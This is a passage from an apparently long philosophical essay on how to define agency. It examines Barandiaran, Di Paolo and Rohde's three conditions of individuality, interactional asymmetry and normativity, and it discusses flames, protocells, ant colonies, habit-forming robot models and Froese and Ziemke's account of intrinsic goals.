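But this makes it hard to account for individuals inside other individuals. The cells of a human body depend on one another, so the largest set would probably be the whole body, and no cell would count as an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several levels of autonomy, such as metabolism, the immune system and the brain. Counting only the largest loop gives too few individuals, but counting every loop gives far too many, since a single cell contains many loops.

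Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde admit that their definition is incomplete. Ideally, they say, someone could apply it almost automatically to a model with unlabeled variables to separate the system from its environment. That would require at least a rule for choosing among loops.

### A candle flame and a protocell

The heat of a candle flame melts the wax below it. The liquid wax climbs the wick and evaporates, and the vapour burns, which produces more heat. The hot gases rise and draw in fresh air. Each of these processes depends on another and enables another, and each soon stops without the rest. So the flame satisfies the first clause, with the solid wax and the surrounding air as part of its environment.

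Tomczyk notes that candle flames and hurricanes are dynamic unities that interact with their environments, but we would definitely not call them agents. The 2009 definition is consistent with this, because its first clause is only meant to identify an individual. The second clause requires an agent to adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain the agent, and a flame fails this because it does nothing to get more wax when the wax runs low.

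Still, the result weakens Jonas's contrast between organisms and artefacts. Nobody assigns a flame its identity, so by this clause a flame has its own identity, as a bacterium does, but a robot that can cross a room does not. In ordinary usage, the robot would probably count as more of an agent than the flame.

Barandiaran discusses systems similar to the flame, including tornadoes and Bénard cells, the rolling currents that form in a layer of liquid heated from below. The overall pattern helps maintain the motions that make it up, and he credits such systems with a rudimentary self. However, he thinks they lack a proper organisation because no molecule contributes in a way specific to it. The simplest of them have only one part, the overall pattern, and one function, maintaining itself. A flame is harder to dismiss on this ground because melting, climbing and burning contribute in different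 ways.

His example of a system with a proper organisation is a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. It takes in food F and runs three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

In one turn of the cycle, the protocell uses one A and one F and produces two A's, one W (waste) and one M (a membrane molecule). Many M's assemble into an envelope that keeps the reactions together. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane bursts or disintegrates. The membrane must also let food in fast enough to keep the reactions running but slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst. The molecules are constantly replaced, so the cell's identity over time can't lie in its material, and Barandiaran locates it in the organisation that persists. The protocell also makes the membrane that controls what enters and leaves it, whereas a flame relies on a wick made by a candle-maker.

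### Acting in order to remain an individual

Barandiaran and colleagues also say that agents define themselves as individuals through their actions. This looks circular, since individuality was meant to be a precondition for action. The circle would be vicious if each had to exist before the other.

A restaurant has to be open to sell dinners, and it stays open only if it sells them. This is not paradoxical, because Monday's takings pay for Tuesday's food. Similarly, a bacterium that is already an individual swims towards sugar, and the sugar helps it remain one, so none of its actions has to create the individual that performs it.

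Another of Stapleton and Froese's cases suggests that a system can be an individual without moving. A self-producing system could persist without moving if its surroundings were very stable and supplied everything it needed. Stapleton and Froese cite some bacteria that live inside other organisms as an example. Such a system may still act in a weaker sense, if controlling what crosses its membrane counts as action. But the definition doesn't allow an agent that isn't an individual.

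The first individuals can't have come into existence through their own actions, so their origin needs a chemical explanation. The explanation of how later individuals arose usually includes their parents.

Barandiaran and colleagues reject treating individuality as a separate matter to be settled first and then ignored. A robot builder can treat it that way because the robot's body stays intact without the program that moves it, but an animal that stops acting doesn't stay intact for long. They note that existing models mostly covered either how an individual forms or how a sensorimotor loop works, and seldom how the loop helps to maintain the individual. They recommend building in some feedback, so that an agent's behaviour affects whether it can continue.

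### Agency in situations

McGann adopts much of this account but locates agency differently. If acting means modulating the coupling between an agent and its environment, he argues, then agency happens in situations rather than inside individuals. He keeps individuals in the account, because the situations must contain agents. But he points out that the 2009 paper concentrates on cases where no agent came before, to avoid a regress. In practice, agents develop among other agents, including prey, predators and members of their own species.

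Part of his support comes from the psychologist Roger Barker, whose team studied everyday behaviour in a small American town. They found that they could predict some aspects of children's behaviour better from the settings the children were in, such as drugstores, arithmetic classes and basketball games, than from the tendencies of the particular child. This is good evidence that settings shape behaviour, but it doesn't show that the setting performs the action instead of the child, because an individual's own action can be highly predictable from its surroundings.

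Interactions that sustain themselves are more difficult cases. Hanne De Jaegher and Tom Froese argue that a social interaction can become a self-sustaining network while the people in it remain autonomous. They deny that such an interaction is an agent but, as McGann remarks, they offer little analysis, noting only that we don't normally think of interactions as having a perspective. In a conversation, each person's talking depends on the other's and enables it, and both stop if one person leaves. So a conversation may well meet the individuality condition, and denying that it is an agent requires one of the other conditions.

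Two systems can influence each other strongly without forming an individual of this kind. Stapleton and Froese describe work by Froese and others in which two interacting robots each had a single artificial neuron. Such a neuron cannot oscillate on its own, because a continuous system with one variable can't. When the robots interacted, the neurons produced oscillations and even chaos. Stapleton and Froese conclude that the two robots and their interaction formed one system. That boundary is reasonable for explaining the oscillations. But separating the robots would stop the oscillations while the robots continued to exist, so by the first clause the pair is not an individual.

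### Swarms, colonies and institutions

The 2009 definition doesn't limit agency to single organisms, and Barandiaran's 2025 version explicitly allows for "individualized collectives". Barandiaran refuses to attribute agency to diffuse causal networks, and notes that actor-network theory, an approach in sociology, uses the term more broadly. It is hard to say when a collection has become an individual.

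Stapleton and Froese begin with flocks of birds. A well-known simulation produces realistic flocking by having each bird avoid collisions, match its neighbours' speed and direction, and stay close to the flock. They think a flock is a real pattern that forms itself, and they leave open whether it is an individual. They doubt that it has norms of its own, because a flock exists if and only if the birds follow the rules, so it has no intermediate condition in which it could be doing badly and correct itself.

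Ant colonies are a more convincing case. The ants are so specialised that they can't survive alone. Chemical markers determine which ants belong, and some ants guard the entrances. The colony also produces new members and keeps its temperature and food supplies within the limits it needs. Stapleton and Froese conclude that such a colony arguably meets all three conditions. They add that its unity is only behavioural, since a colony moves to a new nest only when each ant walks there.

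The cells of an animal's body are so tightly integrated that it is hard to see them as agents. The body constrains what they do and can even make some of them destroy themselves. Stapleton and Froese ask whether the body takes away a cell's agency, but suggest that the cell may look like an agent again when considered in its own tiny surroundings. They treat agency as a matter of degree and say it may be more or less visible at different scales and over different periods. But visibility concerns how we identify agents, whereas their argument about the bacterium concerned what it is in itself. The two claims are compatible if cells and bodies really are agents to different degrees. But if whether a cell counts as an agent changes only because the observer has changed scale, Stapleton and Froese have given up some of what they claimed for the bacterium.

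Human groups differ from ant colonies because people can leave. Tomczyk reports John Mingers's objection that an organisation's members can hardly form its boundary, because the organisation doesn't produce them and they can belong to several organisations at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that a social system consists of communications instead of people, and that each communication gives rise to others. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from the people who make them.

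The first clause seems to support Luhmann, because it requires only that processes sustain one another. A company's invoicing, purchasing and hiring may do this even if none of them produces an employee. The employees' bodies would then belong to the company's environment, since they would keep functioning if the company closed. This is an odd way to describe a company, though it fits Stapleton and Froese's observation that institutions outlast the people who pass through them.

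Tomczyk concludes that some groups can be autonomous agents, even though a group isn't alive. She concedes that a group's living members enable it to meet the conditions. Stapleton and Froese also allow that institutions may qualify, but they are glad that societies are not organisms, because a stronger group agent would leave people with less freedom.

### People with machines

Tomczyk reaches the same conclusion about a person using a smartphone or a computer program. She draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea of the extended mind, that a person and a device can form a single cognitive system if each continuously affects the other. She accepts that only the person has intentions and sets the system's boundary. But she thinks it doesn't matter which part does these things, and she counts the whole system as the agent.

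It does seem to matter under the first clause. The phone stops working if nobody charges it, but its owner's metabolism continues if the phone breaks. The dependence goes one way, so the two don't form an individual, however much they exchange. An implanted heart pump would be different if the patient had to recharge it, because each would then keep the other going. One could also treat finding the way with the phone's map as the system, since the walking and the directions depend on each other, but that individual would last only until the person arrives.

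Tomczyk allows for such different descriptions. Even if a system draws its own boundary, she says, investigators have to recognise that boundary from their own perspective, and they may include or exclude processes according to their research goals. She doesn't think this conflicts with the enactive approach, because there may be many overlapping autonomous systems and the observer only selects one of them. That is a fair reply if all of these systems exist whether or not anyone selects them, but if the observer's goals help to determine what counts as a system, the account again depends on the observer that the regress argument was supposed to remove.

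Fred Cummins returns to the example of a kitten whose mother moves it closer to keep it warm. He argues that if we treat the cat family as one system, the movement starts inside that system and the family meets all three conditions for agency.

The first clause, in its stricter form, gives some grounds for denying that mother and kitten are one individual, because the kitten needs its mother's warmth but she would survive without the kitten. Milk is a harder case, because the kitten can't live without it and the mother stops producing it if nothing suckles. Her milk production and the kitten's feeding therefore sustain each other, while the rest of her body depends on neither. If we apply the condition strictly, the individual includes the kitten and the mother's milk production but not the rest of her body.

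## Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde on what makes a change an action

We can know that the kitten and its mother are two individuals without knowing which of them moved the kitten. Every individual exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but nobody would call most of these exchanges actions. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that we speak only metaphorically when we say that the sun rises. Their second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be a source of activity. They tried to define this in terms of energy and then statistics, found counterexamples to both definitions, and settled on a requirement weaker than causation.

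### The source of the energy

Stuart Kauffman had tried to explain agency by the flow of energy, as had Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno. A cell couples chemical reactions that release energy to others that need it. Energy from food can then drive reactions that would not otherwise happen, and these help to build the structures that channel the energy. On this account, a cell acts when it pumps ions out through its membrane or swims towards food, but not when water floods in and bursts it or a current carries it across a pond.

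The account works well for many cases. Barandiaran notes that slightly longer days in spring can set billions of migratory birds flying. The daylight triggers the flight, but the birds supply the energy, which seems a good reason to say that the birds are doing the flying.

A gliding bird is a harder case, because the wind mostly pushes it along while it steers with slight movements of its wings. If an action has to run mainly on the agent's own energy, gliding hardly counts as one. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that saying the small wing movement causes the flight towards the target relies on a different notion of cause. In their view, an agent often "surfs" outside forces instead of resisting them.

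Their later example of Parkinson's disease is a counterexample of the opposite kind. The patient's own muscles power the tremor, yet nobody thinks trembling is something she does. So supplying most of the energy for a movement is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it an agent's action.

### The main statistical influence

One could instead record the system and its environment over time and measure how well each predicts the other. If changes in a bird's nervous system reliably precede and help predict changes in its path, this suggests the bird is in control. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such measures typically assume that the statistical properties of the data stay constant and that the system is close to linear. Many living systems meet neither assumption.

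The measures also misclassify the person who dives off a cliff. Gravity, air friction and wind dominate almost the whole drop, as they do when someone falls, so the environment would count as the main influence on the diver too.

Suppose a characteristic slip of the foot preceded every fall, just as a push of the legs precedes every dive. Given a large enough sample of plunges, statistics could then sort them into two groups, but somebody would still have to say which group consisted of actions.

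### Changing the conditions of the interaction

Strictly speaking, Barandiaran and colleagues say, the coupling between a system and its environment is symmetrical, since each affects the other. What distinguishes an agent is that it can alter some of the conditions under which this happens. They call such an alteration a modulation of the coupling and write it as the third of these equations:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
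- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p ∈ Q

The symbols apply to the diver as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the dive |
|---|---|---|
| S | The state of the agent | Her posture, movement and muscle tension |
| E | The state of the environment | The rock, air and water around her |
| dS/dt, dE/dt | How fast each state is changing | How her body and her surroundings are moving |
| Q | The conditions and constraints on the coupling, including those inside each system | Gravity, the limits of her joints, the ground under her feet |
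| F_Q, G_Q | The rules that give the two rates of change from S and E, under conditions Q | Standing on rock follows one pattern, falling through air another |
| p | The part of Q that the agent modulates | Her contact with the ground |
| Δp | A change in p | Her feet leave the rock |
| T | The interval during which the agent makes the change | The moments of take-off |
| H_T | The rule by which the agent's state produces the change during T | Her muscle movements carry her off the edge |

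Before the jump, she presses on the rock and the rock holds her up. Then a sequence of muscle movements, which are changes in S, removes that support. The laws of physics stay the same, but she now interacts with her surroundings as a body falling through air. She can't change gravity or the height of the cliff, which also belong to Q. In the middle of a field, the same movements would only carry her forward a little, so what she does depends on the rest of Q as well as on her muscles.

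The third equation applies only during T, so an agent doesn't have to modulate its coupling all the time, though it must do so systematically and repeatedly. In extreme cases an agent may only be able to stop an interaction, as a mussel does by closing its shell. The equation also covers the gliding bird, because tilting a wing changes how the wind acts on the bird, however little energy the tilt takes.

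However, the equation doesn't clearly separate diving from falling. If a gust blows someone off the cliff, the change in p comes from the environment. But if she trips over her own feet, it comes from her own movements, just as in the dive. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that an action is also aimed at some outcome, which interactional asymmetry doesn't fully capture. They cover this with their third condition, normativity.

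### Parkinson's tremor and whose standard counts

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and her tremor comes from her own body. It can also change how she interacts with things, for instance by shaking a cup out of her hand. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the tremor is still not an action because it doesn't follow any goal or norm of hers. They reserve the word "regulation" for modulation that a system carries out in order to satisfy a norm. (They use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably, although a norm is often a limit to respect and a goal a particular state to reach, because they think the difference hardly matters in the simplest cases.)

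An observer could easily supply a standard for the tremor. Someone might put a paintbrush in the patient's hand and find that the tremor mixes paint very well, but that would not make the tremor an action. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde conclude that a norm must come from the agent's own nature, not from somebody judging on its behalf. They add that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside shouldn't serve as a model of agency. The vacuum robot's performance measure is such a function.

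They also agree with Marieke Rohde and John Stewart that behaviour alone is a poor basis for attributing norms, and that one should study the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a tremor and a deliberate wave of the hand might look alike on film.

The tremor may not show that the normativity condition is needed. When they introduce interactional asymmetry, Barandiaran and colleagues say that isolated internal mechanisms do not drive an agent to act, because the agent drives itself as a whole. If the tremor comes from a faulty part of the motor system, it arguably fails the asymmetry condition already. The stumble might be a better example, since her whole body takes part in the movement that carries her over the edge.

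### Five systems

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their three conditions to five cases. In substance, their verdicts are these:

| System | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container limits it from outside | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it produces and maintains itself and its membrane | No, its organisation doesn't cause the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits it, for example by balancing its sugar concentration | No |
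| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes, the body produces and maintains itself | Yes, the movements come from the body | No, they don't respond to any internal norm | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes, it produces and repairs itself | No, the mother drives the interaction | Yes, its temperature stays within the limits it can survive | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient | Yes, it produces and maintains itself and its membrane | Yes, the movements come from the bacterium | Yes, it regulates them internally, and they are linked to its self-maintenance | Yes |

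The osmosis and kitten cases depend on distinguishing who sets a norm from who acts on it. The title of a later paper, *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013), marks a similar distinction. A surgical patient is in the same position as the kitten, because the operation may save her life but the surgeon performs it.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's reasons for their verdicts don't quite match their definition of interactional asymmetry. They credit both the tremor and the bacterium with asymmetry because each system is "the energetic and dynamic source" of its movements, but they had just argued that energy is an unreliable guide and replaced it with modulation. A gliding bird would do well by the modulation standard in their equations but badly by the standard in their table.

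The five cases also don't include a system that lacks individuality but meets the other two conditions. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde could hardly have included one, because they think a system must be an individual before it can be a source of activity or have norms. The table therefore doesn't independently test whether individuality is necessary. A robot that steers itself very well but has no self-maintaining organisation would have been a harder case than a gas.

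### From two clauses to three conditions

The three conditions describe what an agent is like. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted a "generative" definition, which describes an organisation capable of producing those features. Its first clause requires a network of processes that sustain one another and depend on certain conditions in the environment. The second requires the system to modulate its coupling with the environment adaptively. A modulation is a system-dependent change in the constraints that determine the coupling. It is adaptive if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

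Individuality follows from the first clause because processes that need one another form a unit. Norms also follow from it, because such a network can break down. If a cell needs a certain concentration of sugar, some states of its surroundings are good for it and others bad, regardless of who observes it. The second clause accounts for the asymmetry. It also connects the asymmetry to the norms, because the organisation that needs the sugar also determines how the cell changes its coupling with its surroundings.

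Matteo Mossio, a philosopher of biology, puts the same idea more briefly. A system is an agent if its own organisation enables its behaviour and its behaviour helps to maintain that organisation. The tremor meets the first condition, at least loosely, but not the second.

Taken literally, the second clause rules out failed actions. If a bacterium swims towards a poison that resembles a nutrient, the change in its coupling doesn't help to maintain it, so by this clause the bacterium wasn't acting as an agent. But normativity was supposed to allow for agents that fail. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency for a particular coupling, which suggests a more sensible reading, in which this way of swimming only has to help the bacterium generally. Whether it does depends on which circumstances count as normal, and the definition doesn't say how to choose them.

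For Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, an action need not respond to a direct threat to survival. An animal can respond to a tension or imbalance and so avoid more serious trouble later, as when it eats long before it is in danger of starving. But the system must be involved as a whole. They think a subsystem that regulated everything else by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state, would act on the agent as an outside constraint. They admit that this requirement makes reflexes hard to classify, because a reflex may protect the animal while operating independently of most of it.

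### Whether modulation requires perception

The three conditions don't include perception, which Biehl's definition requires. In the third equation, the change in p depends only on S. The environment can influence that change indirectly, because it affects S through the first equation, but the third equation doesn't require this influence.

Suppose a mussel opened and closed its shell by an internal clock that happened to match the tides. Opening at high tide would help it feed, so the modulation would be adaptive even if the tide had no influence on its timing. The mussel would still depend on its surroundings, as the first clause requires, and a shortage of food would eventually affect its behaviour. That is probably enough for perception in the undemanding sense, which counts any environmental influence on later behaviour. But the mussel wouldn't be using information about the tide to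 decide when to open.

Barandiaran and colleagues seem to expect more than this. They describe simple organisms as detecting processes as well as regulating them, and they quote Di Paolo's account of an action, which begins with "the sensing of a negative tendency". If modulation has to compensate for something going wrong, the system must register the problem. The problem could be internal, so the definition appears to presuppose sensitivity to the system's own condition, with perception of the environment following indirectly.

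The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, steers by changing how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, reverse direction. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde say that it has no access to its own movement through space, and that its environment amounts to a chemical concentration that rises and falls. Such steering is called chemotaxis. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) say that research since Julius Adler's work in the 1960s had mostly treated chemotaxis as independent of metabolism. Every available simulation did the same, although recent studies had found many cases in which chemotaxis depended on metabolism. So they built what they call the simplest artificial protocell capable of metabolism-based chemotaxis.

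In his thesis, *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, Matthew Egbert gives a simple rule for such an organism: "If I am healthy now, keep doing the same". An organism that follows this rule needs no detector for any particular food. If a nutrient improves its metabolism, it keeps swimming as it was, even if its ancestors never encountered that nutrient.

The bacterium in the table steers in this way, which depends on its metabolism. A bacterium whose steering ignored its metabolism would swim towards an attractant even when it couldn't use the attractant. The second clause seems to include that bacterium too, if the attractant is usually food. But its steering works rather like a reflex, and the definition is unclear about reflexes.

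### A habit as an individual

A dive into the sea does nothing to maintain the diver's metabolism and might kill her. To count as an action under the second clause, the dive has to help maintain something else. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this because they count habits among the processes that can sustain one another. They thought robots might achieve agency through habits, since a robot could have a self-maintaining way of behaving without a metabolism.

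Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a computer model of such habits. They compare it to a trail across a field. The more people use a trail, the less grass grows on it, and the more likely the next person is to take it. In the model, the robot's controller corresponds to the grass.

At any moment, the readings of the robot's sensors and the settings of its motors define a point in an abstract space. A robot with one sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional space, and one with three sensors and five motors has an eight-dimensional space. As the robot moves about, the controller stores a series of records, each of which contains:

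- the point where the robot was in this space;
- the direction and speed at which its sensor and motor values were changing;
- a weight, which partly determines how much influence the record has.

When the robot comes near a point it has visited before, the records push its motors to do roughly what they did last time. Each repetition strengthens this tendency. Patterns that the robot has performed often and recently are the most likely to recur.

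Most earlier models of habit included a separate reward signal that marked which results the system should repeat. Egbert and Barandiaran left this out, so the habits that form don't depend on a designer's list of good outcomes. They connected their controller to simulated robots in one- and two-dimensional environments, and under certain conditions self-maintaining patterns of behaviour appeared. These patterns depended on the controller, the robot's body and the environment together.

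Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, then applied the 2009 definition to behaviour in this model. He argues that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. He compares this adaptation with both kinds of bacterial chemotaxis and points out how interactional asymmetry and normativity affect each other.

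The individual here is the habit, a pattern of behaviour, not the robot. Its norm is that it should continue, and the robot's body has nothing to gain or lose from this. The asymmetry must also belong to the habit. The motors move whatever happens, so movement alone doesn't show that the habit is modulating anything. The test is whether the structure that makes up the habit changes the interaction in a way that preserves the habit, and this test already includes a norm.

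The model supports the claim that the definition doesn't require life, though it is a simulation, and its designers wrote the rule that repetition strengthens a pattern. It also makes the definition look permissive, since a habit of driving in pointless circles could meet its own norm perfectly. Similarly, smoking helps maintain the smoking habit but damages the smoker. The second clause requires only that some of a system's processes benefit, so it gives no way to decide between the habit and the smoker. In the model, it is also unclear where the habit ends and the environment it is supposed to regulate begins, because the pattern extends across the controller, body and environment.

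### Parameters and variables

In the third equation, p is a parameter, a condition that shapes how the variables S and E affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a parameter or as another variable. This concession is serious because they introduced individuality and norms to avoid depending on an observer.

Whether a thermostat meets this condition depends on how someone writes the model, though it fails the other conditions either way. Let S be the bend in its metal strip, E the room temperature and p the electrical contact. At certain moments the strip opens or closes the contact, which changes how the room temperature develops, so the thermostat modulates its coupling with the room. But the contact could equally be the thermostat's state, as it was in the simple perception-action loop. The model then has just two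 variables affecting each other, which leaves nothing for the third equation to describe.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial reply. They say some constraints are non-holonomic, which means that one can't integrate them mathematically and so absorb them into the description of the variables. Their example is the diver's relation to the edge of the cliff. The rock stops her feet from moving down but not up, so the constraint is an inequality, unlike the constraint on a bead that has to stay on a wire.

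The reply rules out one way of rewriting the model, but there are others. The rock can also be treated as a very stiff spring that gives slightly under her feet. Support is then a force that depends on the positions of her feet and the rock and disappears when they separate, so the constraint becomes an ordinary interaction between variables.

A further difficulty remains even if everyone agrees on the parameters. Nightfall changes how a bird interacts with its surroundings, and the bird can't do anything about it. The environment is then modulating the coupling, according to the third equation with the letters exchanged. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde say that the environment typically doesn't do this, except by accident, but nightfall is as systematic and repeated as anything a bird does. The obvious difference is that night doesn't fall in order to keep anything going. This suggests that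 asymmetry can't identify the agent without normativity, and the authors think progress will probably require connecting the two. They also mention comparing the complexity of the mechanisms that produce the behaviour with that of the coupling, but don't develop the idea.

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia reject specifying in advance which conditions an agent can change. They also doubt that one should identify the individual before looking for asymmetry, because they think the agent's boundary may shift as it interacts with its environment.

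Their model has three two-state units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment influences the sensor, which influences the motor, which influences the environment. An extra connection from the motor back to the sensor lets these two units affect their own input. For each group of units, the researchers calculated Φ, which measures how much more the group constrains its own past and future states than it would if it were cut in two at its weakest point. They take the group with the highest Φ to mark the system's boundary at that moment.

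When the extra connection was weak, all three units together had the highest Φ. When it was strong, the sensor and motor had the highest Φ as a pair, but they were almost blind to the environment. At a strength of about 1.1, the lead passed back and forth. Aguilera and colleagues interpret this as an agent opening and closing its loop with the environment, and they measure it by

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

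where ΔΦ is the pair's Φ minus that of all three units, and the angle brackets stand for an average over time. If the same group always leads, the two terms are equal and A is zero. If ΔΦ were 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, A would be 0.1.

They also used simulated evolution to produce agents that had to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, while the light moved at random. Most of the best agents scored zero on A across most settings. The main exception was when the agent's connections with the environment were barely strong enough for it to do the task. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that an agent needs this kind of asymmetry when the task is possible but difficult.

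Their method avoids the choice between parameters and variables. Only the sensor and motor pair and the full set of three units had a Φ above zero, so the calculation identified the pair as a possible agent. But the researchers chose the three units and added the connection that made the pair stand out. The measure also leaves out norms. In the first version of the model, the units have no task and nothing they do can make them break down, yet A rises above zero near 1.1.

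## Froese and Ziemke's requirement that goals be the system's own

Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that a task assigned to a system by its designer is not the system's own goal. Aguilera and colleagues assigned such a task when they selected simulated agents for staying in a lit square, and Russell and Norvig's designer does so by scoring a vacuum cleaner on clean floors. Froese and Ziemke say that for things to matter to a robot itself, and not only to the people who build and watch it, the robot would have to keep itself in existence by its own activity and respond when that activity is going badly.

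Froese and Ziemke criticize embodied AI, which Rodney Brooks and other roboticists started in the late 1980s. Brooks's robots kept checking the world itself instead of consulting an internal model of it, which soon goes out of date. Froese and Ziemke count this as progress. Following Di Paolo, they hold that a closed perception-action loop is necessary for purposeful behaviour, which requires some form of feedback, but that the loop is not sufficient. They want models that explain natural agents, and they accept that an engineer may have no reason to care about what embodied AI lacks.

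### Thermostats and hungry robots

Stan Franklin wrote in 1995 that any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", has a single overriding concern, which is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that the thermostat's agenda comes from outside it, so its concern is only a metaphor. An observer can correctly describe a system's behaviour as directed at a goal even if the system doesn't have that goal.

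Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs that encode hunger and thirst and help determine what it does. Froese and Ziemke object that labelling an input "motivational" doesn't make it a motivation for the robot. They borrow an argument the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used against older AI programs. If a program needs someone to tell it which facts matter, telling it that food matters only gives it another fact. The hunger input has the same problem, because an observer still has to supply its meaning.

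Many roboticists add a value system, a component that gives a robot feedback on its actions so that it can learn. According to Froese and Ziemke, this only complicates the path from the robot's sensors to its motors. Let s be everything the sensors have registered so far and m the command to the motors. A simple robot computes m = f(s). A robot with a value system first computes a value v = g(s) and then a command m = h(s, v). But this is m = h(s, g(s)), which is still a function of s alone. So if the simple robot had no goals of its own, it is hard to see how the more complicated function could provide them.

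However, the same substitution can be made for a rat. If s includes the signals from its stomach, the brain areas that handle hunger also drop out of the equation, leaving a function from nerve signals to muscle contractions. Nobody concludes from this that rats don't want food. The substitution therefore shows only that a system's own goals, if there are any, must depend on something besides the function. Froese and Ziemke think they depend on the kind of body that the function controls.

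Others have drawn the same conclusion. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) revives Nasuto and Bishop's criticism of "tin-can robotics", their term for the expectation that a robot with enough sensors, behaviours and capacity to adapt would eventually become a genuine agent. Nasuto and Bishop held that this expectation confuses complicated behaviour with intrinsic significance, which they thought depended on bodily states such as hunger, pain and metabolic need.

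### Why perception may presuppose an agent

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë describe perceiving as a skilful way of exploring one's surroundings. A person looking at a cup, for example, has a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if she moved her head, and she can only have learned this by moving herself. Froese and Ziemke argue that exercising a skill requires an agent with an intention. If so, O'Regan and Noë's theory presupposes an agent and can't use the perception-action loop to explain what an agent is.

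The argument affects only people who accept such a demanding theory. In the undemanding sense of "perceive", a thermostat perceives without intending anything. It is also doubtful that using a skill always requires a separate intention, since people keep their balance while thinking about something else.

### Jonas on machines and organisms

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to explain purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system reduces the difference between its present state and a target. Hans Jonas discussed a torpedo of this kind, which detects a ship and steers towards it. He asked whether the torpedo was a whole with its own identity that could have a purpose and make decisions, or only a detector connected to a steering mechanism. He thought purposive action required a centre of concern between perception and movement.

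Jonas traced this concern to metabolism. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism has to keep going because "to be going is its very existence", and it can fail. At minimum, it is therefore concerned with continuing to exist. Froese and Ziemke call the machine's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing". A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot and can resume work once someone charges it, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies and decomposes.

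Jonas also described what he called needful freedom. An organism is free in that it doesn't depend on any particular matter, since it replaces its molecules throughout its life, but it needs a constant supply of new ones. A robot doesn't need to replace its material to remain the same robot.

The contrast between machines and organisms has exceptions. Clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, during which their metabolism practically stops, and some develop normally after thawing, so an organism can be at rest and still exist. The contrast isn't restored by saying that a frozen embryo isn't living and has only preserved the structure it needs to start again, because the robot with the flat battery has done that too. It seems better to base the contrast on precariousness. At ordinary temperatures an organism's parts break down unless its own activity repairs or replaces them,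 whereas most of a robot's parts last longer if nobody uses them.

### Kant's natural purposes

Froese and Ziemke find an earlier version of this idea in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning that it is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree produces other trees of its species, produces itself as it grows, and has parts that preserve one another. Kant gave two criteria for a natural purpose:

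- every part exists for the sake of the other parts and of the whole;
- the parts form a whole because each is both cause and effect of the others' form.

A watch meets the criterion that its parts exist for one another, since the spring is there to drive the wheels and the wheels to move the hands. But no wheel produces another wheel, so the watch fails the criterion that its parts produce one another. Its purpose comes from the watchmaker and the owner. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll similarly compared a watch, which a watchmaker assembles from finished parts, with a newt, which starts as one cell and grows its organs.

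Kant thought that people could not make sense of organisms without the idea of a purpose, but that this idea belonged to how they judge organisms and had no place in a scientific explanation. Froese and Ziemke think that it now has a place in one, because theories of complex systems can describe how local processes form a whole that then constrains them. These theories may well explain how something can produce itself. But Kant also doubted whether its purpose exists apart from anyone's judgement, and a better theory of self-production doesn't obviously settle that.

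### Constitutive autonomy

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined self-production more exactly and called it autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in space. The standard example is a cell, whose metabolism and membrane maintain each other.

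Varela later complained that people were applying the term "autopoiesis" too loosely, even to social institutions. He introduced organisational closure for the wider class of systems whose processes depend on one another for their generation and form a recognisable unit in whatever domain they exist. The domain need not be chemical, so the class includes nervous and immune systems. Froese and Ziemke call the resulting property constitutive autonomy. They add that the system must sustain itself under precarious conditions, in which it would otherwise disintegrate.

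Constitutive autonomy is nearly the same as Barandiaran and colleagues' criterion for an individual, a network of mutually dependent processes, and it has the same difficulty with candle flames. But Froese and Ziemke use it mainly to explain goals. They claim that a system must have constitutive autonomy to have intrinsic goals, because nothing is good or bad for a robot that would remain the same robot whatever it did.

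### Adaptivity

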